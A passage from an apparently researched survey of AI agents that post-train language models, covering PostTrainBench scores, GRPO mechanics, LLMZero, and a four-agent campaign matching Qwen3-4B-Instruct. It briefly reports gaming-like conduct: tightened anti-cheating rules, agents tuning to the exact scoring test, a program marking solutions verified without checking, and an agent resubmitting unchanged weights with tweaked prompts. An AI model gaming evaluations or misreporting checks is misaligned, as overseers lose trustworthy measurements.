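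Gao and colleagues tried to put the same knowledge into the agent's weights. They turned research papers and existing test suites into 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them, and fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on 324 good sessions. Before fine-tuning, the model completed at least one training run on only 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench tasks; afterwards it did so on all 28. Its score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80 under the same conditions. The practice tasks closely resembled the benchmark, so the gains may not carry over to other training work. But the result suggests that much of what PostTrainBench measures is a routine that a fairly small model can learn from a few hundred examples.

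Another option is to give agents more time and hardware, but a longer deadline alone is not enough. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because the agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Intology (2025) built its system Locus to keep experimenting for several days, and announced in November 2025 that Locus had outperformed human experts on RE-Bench with the same resources. Intology later applied Locus to post-training. According to Zhou and colleagues, the system extends PostTrainBench to a parallel search over several days and still produces a separate specialist for every test. Results from such a search are not comparable with those of one agent working on one GPU for ten hours.

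### Scores during 2026

The best score rose by about ten points between March and November. The table combines figures from the March paper, Rank and colleagues' later conference version, and the official results for version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Gao and colleagues collected in November from the leaderboard and developers' technical reports.

| Agent's model | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
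| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | March paper |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | March paper |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | March paper |
| Best agent | 27.9 | Conference version |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | Version 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | Version 1.1 |
| Official instruct releases | 51.1 | All three |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official releases, and Opus 4.8 closed 60%. Claude Fable 5 has also been tested, so the current top score may well be higher. Gao and colleagues measured a score of 36.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent that often used distillation, but they gave it the AutoTrainess tools and pre-downloaded datasets.

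These scores are not strictly comparable over time. The July release of version 1.1 tightened the protections against cheating, and under the current scoring a trained model that does worse than its base model receives the base model's score. The March results include two agents with averages slightly below the base level, so that rule is probably newer. Scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 has scored 20.2, 23.2, 26.2 and 26.9 in different laboratories and harnesses, a spread as large as the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A gap of one or two points between neighbours on the leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better.

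The overall rise is large enough that it probably reflects a change in what the agents achieve. Rank and colleagues predicted that reaching a score of about 30 would be relatively easy, because teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers would be enough. A rough check, which combines few-shot prompting on six tests with the official level on BFCL, gives a somewhat lower figure of 24.3. The best agents in March scored just below that, so better formatting could explain nearly all of their gains. Opus 4.8 scored more than nine points above 24.3, which is hard to explain without real improvement in the trained models, whether from better data, longer training or distillation.

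### Specialists against general assistants

The official average of 51.1 is a convenient human standard, but the agents and the developers were doing different jobs. Google's instruct version of Gemma has to chat, write code, work in many languages, refuse dangerous requests and call functions, all with one set of weights. The agent trains a separate model for each test and may ruin the model's other abilities. The comparison is therefore between the agent's 28 specialized models and four general assistants.

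The agent also knows the exact test. It can read the questions, match its training examples to the scoring script, and score as many checkpoints as time allows on the same test that determines the final result. There is no second, hidden test to check whether the chosen checkpoint scored well by luck. Some of Gemma's 22-point deficit on BFCL may be because Google's model learned to write function calls slightly differently, which would lose it points under exact matching but hardly matter to a user.

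The developers, however, had teams of experts, many rounds of testing and far more compute. Rank and colleagues put official post-training at thousands of GPU-hours, against ten for the agent. But the agent's ten hours don't include the much greater effort other people put into making the datasets it can download. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models had produced much of the public data the agents used in their own four-agent campaign.

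The net effect of these advantages can't be calculated. An agent that reached 51.1 would have shown that it can match a general assistant on one announced test at a time, which is useful to a company that needs a small model for one narrow job. It would not have shown that it could produce the assistant. Agents could also score above 51.1, since a specialist should beat a generalist of the same size on its own subject, as the function-calling results already show.

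## Building reinforcement-learning runs

Only Claude models tried RL in the March PostTrainBench results, and agents elsewhere also often decline to switch to it. One likely reason is that an RL run has more parts that can fail, several of them without stopping the job.

### What RL adds to the work

An agent that runs RL needs a reward function, a program that turns each answer into a number, instead of a file of good examples. The function is easy to write when the correct answer is a whole number and much harder when quality is a matter of judgement. Mistakes also spread further than in SFT, where a bad example leaves the rest of the data unchanged, because a bad reward changes the model that generates the data for the next step.

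The agent must also coordinate sampling and training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) divides each RL step into four phases: generating answers, computing rewards, computing the probability of each token, and updating the weights. In its runs, each step used 256 questions with eight attempts per question, for a total of 2,048 attempts. Saving checkpoints and testing the model took about a quarter of the running time.

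The timing is harder to manage when the model has to act in an environment, because some attempts take many more turns than others and the GPUs sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. The documentation for Uni-Agent, a framework for this kind of training, reports that a 200-step run took 95.6 hours, and that letting sampling and training proceed more independently cut this to 45.8 hours with little change in the test score. But some attempts then come from slightly outdated weights, which can make training unstable if the lag grows. An agent in Zhou and colleagues' campaign found a useful change to this part of the program.

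Finally, the agent has to notice when the model exploits the reward with answers that score well but aren't good, or collapses into giving nearly the same answer every time. The reward can keep rising in both cases, so the agent has to watch other measures and read some of the answers.

### GRPO step by step

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods often trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO gets that estimate by comparing several answers to the same question:

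1. The model samples G answers to one question.
2. The reward function gives each answer a score, r₁ to r_G.
3. The program computes how far each score lies above or below the group's average. This is the group-relative advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

   where std is the standard deviation.
4. Every token in answer i receives the advantage Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

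If a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rare.

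If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So GRPO can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

Two further terms keep the updates small. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The program maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL.

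With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer gets no further credit once its probability has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model before RL, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. An agent has to choose ε, β, the learning rate, the group size, the maximum answer length and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are.

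### When the reward comes from a judge

The formula optimizes a bad reward just as well as a good one. When no program can check the answers, the reward may have to come from a model acting as a judge. A noisy judge could give high scores to empty or punctuation-only answers, and training on those scores would make the trained model worse.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this kind of error worse. If a judge gives three mediocre answers 0.50 each and an empty one 0.52, the empty answer's advantage is 1.73, the same as the only correct answer received in the multiplication example, although its score is only 0.02 higher than the others. Random errors of this kind would mostly cancel out over many questions, but if the judge scores empty answers even slightly higher on average, the model will produce more of them.

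An agent could catch this quickly by reading ten answers or plotting their average length, but it has to think of doing so. Gao and colleagues found that even leading agents sometimes spent many rounds trying new recipes without examining any specific failures. They also dropped any of their own practice tasks on which a model judge gave substantially different verdicts in repeated trials. An agent could run the same check before training on a judge's scores.

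*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) argues that researchers should publish records of failed experiments, which papers usually leave out, in a form that agents can use. Among the 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench analyzed in the paper, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost. On five open-ended tasks, agents given records of earlier failures progressed faster, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying something new.

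### Agent^2 RL-Bench

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can build RL runs. Its code is part of RD-Agent, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating research. Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, task data, instructions and a grading service. The agent has a fixed budget to write and debug the training pipeline, train the model and submit results for grading. The system records every submission and code change.

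The six tasks fall into three levels, which the revised version of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* describes as follows:

- **Rule-based training:** The data are fixed and a rule scores the answers.
- **Judge-based optimisation:** The score comes from a judge instead of a fixed rule.
- **Online RL:** The model acts in an environment, and the agent must build the loop that collects its attempts and trains on them.

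The best result was on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which the model reads a description of a room and types commands to find, clean, heat or move objects. One agent raised the success rate from about 5% to 93.28% by training the model first with SFT and then with GRPO on fresh attempts in the environment.

This compares well with at least one RL method that researchers designed, CRPS. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists its success rates as 71% to 91%, depending on the category of household task. The comparison is rough because the base models may differ.

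The way GRPO works may explain why the agent needed SFT first. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. *Back to the Definition* (2026) describes a typical set-up for ALFWorld, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 copies of the environment running at once. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all eight attempts in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). That share would be higher if its few successes were concentrated on easy tasks. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups would be wasted if the tasks were equally hard.

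Such a warm-up needs demonstrations. In one experiment in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,120 ALFWorld attempts by a teacher model before starting GRPO. Only 2,375 of those attempts had succeeded.

The gain of roughly 88 points therefore came from SFT and RL together. Chen and colleagues first attributed it to an "RL-only agent", which is misleading because the run began with SFT. Their revised version calls it an "RL-oriented run".

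The other results were much weaker. Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems and six underlying models, and online RL produced the best final result only on ALFWorld. Other methods did best on the remaining five tasks, and supervised training dominated overall. On DeepSearchQA, which requires answering questions by searching the web, the best reported gain was 2.75 points, within the noise. Long searches with a reward only at the end are probably the worst case for GRPO, since each attempt is slow and most groups may contain no success.

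The underlying model also mattered a lot. Within one harness, changing it moved the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. Single runs varied widely, so some of that difference may be luck, but it suggests that the ALFWorld success was far from routine. According to the revised version, stable RL training by agents "remains rare under fixed budgets".

The budget limits what one can infer from this. SFT usually gives quicker gains, so an agent that chooses it may be making the right decision for its score rather than failing at RL. The benchmark also dates from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

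### Searching for a training strategy with LLMZero

*LLMZero*, from researchers at Amazon, tests a narrower ability. People supply a working RL program, and language models decide how to run it. The main system has less freedom than the study's comparison agent, which ran whole jobs with eight skills. A fixed search program builds a tree of training phases, each starting from an earlier checkpoint with new settings. It chooses which branch to extend by balancing high scores against exploration of little-tried paths.

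A model called the proposer, Claude Opus 4.5 in the main experiments, reads the training measurements as text and as graphs. It diagnoses what is wrong, then picks new settings and a checkpoint to resume from. Every 15 minutes, another model call decides whether to stop the current phase by comparing it with the best one so far. These checks ended 62% of phases early.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and LoRA on four tasks, each with 5,000 training questions and 500 test questions. The table gives test scores in percent. Random search means eight runs with randomly chosen settings.

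| Task | Before RL | Fixed human recipe | Random search | Agent with skills | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZero had the highest score on every task, but much of the improvement came simply from running RL with reasonable settings. In chemistry, random search gained 22.5 points, compared with LLMZero's 23.6. LLMZero beat the agent with skills by 1.9 to 3.5 points. With 500 test questions, each of those differences could be chance, though LLMZero led on all four tasks. The agent with skills used far less computing, at most 709 GPU-hours per task against at least 4,159 for LLMZero. After its first eight rounds, LLMZero scored 37.4 in chemistry, barely above the agent's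 37.0 and below random search.

In the chemistry run, the proposer adjusted the training settings in response to problems. During the second phase, the KL term jumped to 16 times its earlier level and the average answer grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, with no matching improvement on the validation questions used to guide the search. The proposer raised the KL penalty fivefold, halved the learning rate and lowered the temperature, and the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. Later, when learning had nearly stalled, it raised the learning rate and sampled 12 answers per question instead of eight. The final validation score was 35.6%.

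This kind of adjustment seems to matter. On the music task, restricting the system to single-phase strategies cut the test score from 82.2% to 72.8%. In a separate experiment, hiding every measurement except the reward lowered the average from 61.5% to 49.5%. The researchers checked the proposer's observations against the training records and found them all correct. Eleven of its 13 changes along the best paths improved the validation score.

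The successful strategies never reduced the maximum answer length or the number of answers per question, but they both raised and lowered the learning rate and temperature on every task. A schedule copied from one task did not work reliably on another. The music schedule scored 58.3% on general science, close to LLMZero's own 58.5%, but only 36.2% on the biomedical questions, below the fixed human recipe.

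Training also partially collapsed in general science. The proposer raised the learning rate too far, then tightened the constraints so much that the model's answers lost their variety. The validation score still rose slightly while the test score fell, so an agent watching only the validation score would have missed the collapse. The proposer loosened the constraints in the next phase and recovered most of the loss, but the final model did not fully surpass the test score from before the collapse.

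Nine of the 19 chemistry subtasks scored 0% before training and stayed at 0% with every method. Most of them required the model to design or modify molecules. The researchers attribute this to an ability that the model lacks at this size. GRPO cannot teach that ability, because when every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. SFT on worked examples might have helped the model produce some correct answers for RL to reinforce, but the researchers did not try it.

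### What agents build and what people supply

On ALFWorld, an agent built the training pipeline and ran it successfully, but the environment already existed and people supplied the task and the grading. People supplied more in the LLMZero experiments, where the open-source library VeRL handled the sampling and training, the reward functions stayed fixed during the comparison, and the proposer received human-written explanations of the measurements. LLMZero's wider pipeline can also write reward functions, although most of the tasks in the study had multiple-choice or short answers that a program could check.

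Agents still depend on such libraries partly because papers give poor instructions for RL. Liu and colleagues found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them. Missing settings made up 26.2% of the gaps. An agent can find missing values by experiment, but each RL experiment may take hours.

Models can also help design the environment. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model being trained studies its own failed attempts and proposes its next training environment, a decision people usually make between stages. Someone still has to provide an environment the model can reconfigure.

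Agents can assemble and tune an RL run with little help when a program can check the answers and the model being trained already sometimes succeeds. For long interactive tasks, they still need a ready-made environment and often supervised fine-tuning first. When the reward comes from another model's judgement, someone needs to test that model before training starts.

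## Turning a raw model into a general assistant

The agents in PostTrainBench could submit a different model for every test. A developer has to release one set of weights that handles mathematics, code, instructions and much else, and training for one of these can damage another. In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues, from ByteDance and three American universities, reported giving agents this harder job. Their four-agent campaign brought a raw base model to about the same average level as its developer's instruct release. To their knowledge, no public result had shown this before.

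### The Athanor campaign

Each of the four agents was Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, running on a machine with eight GPUs. Their one-sentence goal was to train Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base to score as high as possible on six tasks, the development suite. They could see the scores of the base model and of the official release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so they knew what level to aim for.

The agents could train on public datasets, problems they generated, and answers sampled from their own checkpoints. They could not use any other model or write answers by hand. Zhou and colleagues supplied a pool of 447 public datasets with about 384 million rows, after removing 40,113 rows that overlapped with test questions. A row counted as overlapping if it contained at least half of a question's 13-word sequences.

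Every development task had a counterpart in a held-out suite that the agents didn't know about. The counterpart tested the same ability on different material, such as newer contest problems, the other half of a set of logic puzzles, or two types of ALFWorld household task that the agents never practised. The table gives the final scores of the base model, the agents' model and the official release.

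| Ability | Development: base | Agents | Official | Held-out: base | Agents | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.9 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Code | 20.4 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Instruction following | 35.3 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
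| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The agents' model is ahead by 0.8 points on one suite and 0.3 on the other. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the result is a tie. The tie on the held-out suite is more impressive because the agents could not tune their model to those questions.

### The recipe, stage by stage

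During the campaign, the scoring service used stricter conditions than those behind the table above. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, and on five of the six tasks the model had to use greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. Under these conditions, the agents' final model scored 66.1 on the development suite and 46.7 on the held-out suite, compared with 66.4 and 48.0 for the official release. Zhou and colleagues added the final measurement afterwards, with sampled answers of up to 32,768 tokens, because Alibaba's reasoning models had often reached the shorter limit before finishing their answers. The scores for each stage were measured under the campaign conditions.

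| Stage | Best score among the final model's ancestors | GPU-hours for those ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | none |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 61.7 | 306 |
| Weight merging | 65.5 | 0 |
| Self-distillation and more merging | 66.1 | 149 |

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Each agent assembled a mixture of about 300,000 to 600,000 examples covering all six abilities within the first hour, then trained the base model on it for one pass. All four agents took most of their public data from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a collection of long reasoning texts written by a stronger model. The human-supplied starter code scored 36.4 when run unchanged, so the agents' own choices had already added more than ten points at this stage.

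**Reinforcement learning.** Agent 3, whose model had scored 49.7, then examined every answer that had hit the length limit. On the coding task, 351 answers (69%) had hit it, and in 331 of those the model had repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When the model finished an answer, it was right 90% of the time.

After 25 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model's answers under greedy decoding looped as often as before. GRPO trains the model on answers it samples by choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. These sampled answers rarely looped, so training seldom penalised looping.

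The agent stopped the job and rewrote the sampling program so that each training answer had a one-in-four chance of being greedy. A greedy answer that looped scored 0. If a sampled answer to the same question scored 1, the loop received a negative advantage and became less likely. After 20 steps, loops in a small validation set had fallen from 86 to 18, and after 40 steps the model scored 57.3 on the full suite. The agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems, so the new sampling method may not explain the whole gain. The other three agents adopted the method within six hours, and Agent 4's model reached 61.7 with it.

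This was good debugging, and it depended on reading the answers rather than the scores. But some of the gain is specific to the test conditions, because a user who samples answers in the usual way would have seen few loops even before the fix.

**Weight merging.** Merging combines several models by averaging their weights, number by number. The models need the same architecture, and here they all descended from the same base. Let R₁, R₃ and R₄ be the weights of the models that Agents 1, 3 and 4 had trained with RL. Agent 4 computed

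M = 0.25R₁ + 0.25R₃ + 0.5R₄,

which scored 63.3, compared with 61.7 for the best of the three alone. The operation involves no training, so the only real cost is evaluating the result.

Agent 3 then went further. If B is the base model, M − B is the total change that training made to the weights. The agent scaled that change by a factor f:

M_f = B + f(M − B).

Setting f = 1 gives the merged model, while f = 1.2 moves 20% further from the base in the same direction, giving 0.3R₁ + 0.3R₃ + 0.6R₄ − 0.2B. That model averaged 64.0. Agent 4 applied f = 1.3 to a merge that included a newer checkpoint and got 65.5.

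The factor also changed the balance between tasks. Raising f from 1.0 to 1.2 lifted the logic score from 56.4 to 63.0, while raising it from 1.1 to 1.3 lowered the knowledge score from 66.8 to 63.8. The agents wrote down other rules of thumb for each other, such as that averaging two equally strong models from different lineages had added about 2.7 points, but averaging a strong model with weaker ones had added nothing. Each rule is based on very few trials.

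**Self-distillation.** In this stage the agents trained a model on a selection of its own answers. Agent 3 sampled four answers to each training problem from its merged model and kept the shortest one that the scoring rule marked correct. Fine-tuning on the resulting 4,840 answers raised the score from 64.0 to 65.0, but later rounds changed it by at most 0.2. Agent 2 fine-tuned the model that had scored 65.5 on the same answers and got 65.3. It then averaged the result with Agent 3's model, which raised the score to 65.9, and one more round raised it to 66.1. The final submission, another averaged model, also scored 66.1.

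The whole stage therefore improved on the best earlier model by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of 0.8 on the final score. The agents kept the shortest answers mainly to reduce the number of logic answers that ran past the length limit, but this failed. The share over the limit was 17.4% before self-distillation and between 17.5% and 18.9% in the four final models. The model rarely solved the large puzzles, so its samples contained few correct solutions to learn from, and even fewer short ones. GRPO has the same weakness when every answer in a group fails.

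None of the four methods was new, and the starter code already included programs for the first three. The agents contributed the data mixtures, the change to the sampling, the merging formulas, the self-distillation programs and the order in which they used the methods.

The agents also learned to work as a team, prompted by a message from the operator. For nearly 16 hours they only read each other's files. The operator then told them that the team's best model would count as the result, which their instructions had not mentioned. Within 56 seconds, one agent was copying another's checkpoint. From hour 21, every new best model combined the training of several agents. Zhou and colleagues did not run a campaign without sharing, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

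### Time and money

The campaign cost about $11,800. About $10,800 of that was for GPU time, rented at $3.49 per GPU-hour, and $1,074 (9%) was for the agents' model calls. Those calls covered four agents working for more than four days, yet cost about as much as running the agent with skills in the LLMZero study on its most expensive single task. One reason they cost so little is that sessions used no tokens while waiting for jobs, which was most of the time. The agents spent 3.6% of their session time, a combined 15 hours, reasoning about what to do. Almost all the text they read also came from a cache, which is much cheaper than processing it afresh.

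Few jobs failed, and only 41 of the agents' 2,611 commands to the system failed. Jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. GRPO took 40% of those hours, evaluation took 22%, and sampling, mostly for self-distillation, took 17%.

The steps that led to the final model used about 640 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of the 3,086 for all jobs. Much of the rest went to evaluations and to experiments that the agents abandoned. Repeating the recipe would therefore take far less compute than finding it did.

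Returns also diminished quickly. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, or roughly $55 per point gained over the base model. The last six points cost about $8,000, or $1,300 each. During the final two days, the agents added no new training data to the final model's ancestry and only merged their existing models and trained on their own samples. They settled on one recipe early and dropped the few alternatives they tried.

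### How well the comparison holds up

The agents' model and the official release have equal averages but different strengths. The agents' model leads on code, knowledge and multi-step action, but it is 15 to 17 points behind on logic and 6 to 9 behind on mathematics. Without multi-step action, it would also be behind on average, with 61.6 against 63.4 on the development suite and 42.9 against 44.1 on the held-out suite.

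ALFWorld is also the task on which people gave the most specific help. Their starter code included a program that turns public expert solutions to ALFWorld tasks into training examples, and the unmodified code raised the base model's score from 0 to 51.3. The agents' model did well on the two unfamiliar types of household task, so it hadn't simply memorised solutions, but those tasks use the same simulated world and commands. If Alibaba never trained its model on ALFWorld, the agents' lead is weak evidence that their model is better at multi-step work in general.

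On logic, the agents' model solves small puzzles fairly well but rarely solves large ones. Doubling the length limit changed its score by less than half a point, so the limit alone does not explain the deficit. One possible cause is that the training puzzles were mostly small. Agent 3, for example, used only puzzles with at most 16 cells for RL.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. Because the agents trained on reasoning texts, their model writes out its reasoning before it answers, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has no separate thinking phase. Alibaba has also released two reasoning models of the same size, which are arguably a closer match, and both score higher in the final measurement. The older one, Qwen3-4B, gets 73.3 on the development suite and 50.6 on the held-out suite. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 gets 80.5 and 63.0. The agents closed 80% of the gap between the base model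 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on the development suite and 72% on the held-out suite. That is a strong result for four days' work, but it falls short of the best that Alibaba achieved at this size.

People also built everything around the research, from the job system to the starter code. Running the starter code without any research closed 40% of the gap to the instruct release on the development suite and 30% on the held-out suite. Zhou and colleagues had refined the system over several campaigns, reading the agents' sessions after each one to find slow steps and confusing commands. The lone agent wasted half its time on an oversized training run, which suggests that agents would probably have made less progress in 104 hours if they had needed to build all this themselves.

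The tests only partly support calling the finished model a general assistant. All six tasks have answers that a program can check, and neither suite tests open conversation, writing style, languages other than English or the refusal of dangerous requests, all of which matter in a released assistant. The agents may have improved or damaged these abilities without anyone noticing.

Finally, this was one campaign on one small model. Each of the four agents submitted a model, and all four models scored within 1.6 points of the official release on both suites. These results are not independent, because the agents had been sharing checkpoints since about hour 16.

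### Where the training data came from

Stronger models had written much of the public data, so the ban on using other models was less strict than it sounds. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled alone made up 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. The comparison is still reasonably fair on this point, because Alibaba also trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of its larger ones. But the recipe depends on someone having already trained a better model and published its outputs, which would be a problem for agents trying to build the world's most capable model.

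The agents were good at noticing when data had the wrong form. Each displayed 30 to 70 excerpts from candidate datasets in the first six hours. They rejected datasets whose reasoning exceeded the length limit, dropped 1,093 instruction examples that the reward function could not score, and fixed a filter that had marked every logic puzzle as a duplicate.

The agents also caught some problems by looking at what a model had learned. Agent 2 wrote a program that solves logic puzzles step by step and fine-tuned a model on about 6,900 of the program's solutions. The model's logic score dropped from about 49 to 27. The agent read the model's answers and noted that it had copied the style of the solutions but "asserts unjustified deductions". The agent then discarded the data.

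The agents rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. One noted that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned to filter them out, but never ran the filter. Elsewhere, a program marked solutions as verified without comparing them with the expected output. Wrong answers are especially harmful in RL, where the reward depends on them, but nobody has measured how much harm they did in this campaign. The lack of checking is puzzling because checking a few hundred answers would have taken few resources compared with a GRPO run.

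Agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, also published in October 2026, looked at their data even less. In 49 of the 50 rounds for which the researchers logged this, the agent did not open any full examples before choosing its training set. In one of those rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol selected 25,908 examples. However, the tools did show short previews, and each round lasted only about 30 minutes, while Zhou and colleagues' agents had days.

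### Gains in one subject and losses in another

*ParetoRSI-Gym* tests the same basic problem under much tighter limits. An agent tries to improve one model in five subjects at once: mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. In each of five rounds, it searches Hugging Face for data, selects up to 40,000 examples or 15 million tokens, and chooses which earlier checkpoint to train. A fixed program then fine-tunes the model with LoRA for one pass and returns a score for each subject, along with the model's answers. The final result comes from separate questions that the agent never sees.

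The researchers tested three agents on three base models with 3 to 7 billion weights. For each run, they picked the checkpoint with the best average on the visible questions and scored it on the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code raised the hidden-question score by an average of 2.3 points across the five subjects and three models. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex raised it by 0.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in CheetahClaw, an open-source harness, lowered it by 0.3.

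Qwen3-4B-Base, the model from the Athanor campaign, was one of the three. When Opus 5 chose the data, its code score rose from 65.0 to 71.9 and its medical score from 39.4 to 43.7. Science rose by 1.4 points, finance did not change, and mathematics fell from 65.3 to 61.0. The largest gain in the study was in medicine, where another model, Ministral-3-3B, rose from 23.7 to 38.5. As in PostTrainBench, part of this gain came from formatting, because the base model often didn't end its answer with the letter of an option.

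Mathematics scores fell in most runs. In one, Opus 5 lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 20.1 points in the first round. In the second round, Opus 5 started again from the base model with the same settings but different data, and the score rose above its starting level. The researchers link such falls to the agents' tendency to pick datasets with short answers. A base model that already works through problems at length may learn from such data to skip the intermediate steps.

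The agents also had trouble keeping their gains. In 24 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, the final checkpoint scored lower than the one that had looked best during the run. No single checkpoint was best in every subject, either. In 43 of the 45 combinations, another round's checkpoint scored higher in that subject than the selected one, by 2.0 points on average. Merging checkpoints might have recovered part of this loss, as it did for the Athanor agents, but the fixed training program did not allow it.

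The harness again made a large difference. When agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each result comes from a single run, so the order could easily change, although the range is wide.

The 2.3-point gain is much smaller than the 39 points the Athanor agents added on their held-out suite. The tests differ, and the base models in *ParetoRSI-Gym* started with much higher scores, so they had less to gain from learning to answer in the right form. The Athanor agents also had days instead of a few half-hour rounds, and they could use RL, merging and thousands of GPU-hours. The contrast suggests that choosing data well is only part of making a good general model, and that agents are not yet reliable even at that when they have little time to test their choices.

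### People as the judges

Both projects gave the agents a score to improve. Much of what makes an assistant good has no such score, so developers also ask people to compare answers. *RSI Arena* (Zhou et al., 2026) describes a contest in which ten agents each post-train the same 30-billion-parameter base model on a shared cluster, and human preferences determine the ranking.

This leaves more of the measurement to the agents, because people still decide who wins but an agent cannot consult them after every experiment. The agents in *RSI Arena* chose between checkpoints using tests they had written themselves, which ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Eight prompts can hardly distinguish two similar models. Several agents were more careful and replaced their nominated model only when a new one beat it on their tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash required a win on at least two of its three tests.

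The training recipes were conventional. All ten agents used fine-tuning, and six added preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Some tried to keep test questions out of their data. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, removed 92,477 examples on the first day. On the second, it checked its data against ten more benchmarks and removed another 113,686.

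Five of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's nominations had the same weights as an earlier one. The agent had changed only the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) or how the model picked its tokens. Such changes can make answers more pleasant to read at almost no cost, and a developer would be sensible to try them. But they also mean that a rise in human preference doesn't necessarily come from better training.

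## Small pretraining runs and speed records

In the experiments described so far, agents started from an already pretrained base model. Pretraining a useful model costs too much for agents to experiment with. But a very small model can now learn to predict text in under two minutes on one machine, so an agent can repeat all of pretraining hundreds of times, changing the program slightly each time.

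### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 (124 million weights) as fast as possible. The clock stops when the model's loss on text held back from training reaches 3.28, which means it gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Contestants must use eight H100 GPUs and train on FineWeb, a public web corpus, but they may change nearly everything else, including the architecture.

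METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

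The best-known invention from the contest is Muon, an optimiser (the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes). A gradient matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where the diagonal entries of S (the singular values) give the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces a running average of recent gradients with something close to UVᵀ, so the update has about the same strength in every direction. It computes this replacement with little compute by applying a polynomial, x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵, to the singular values several times.

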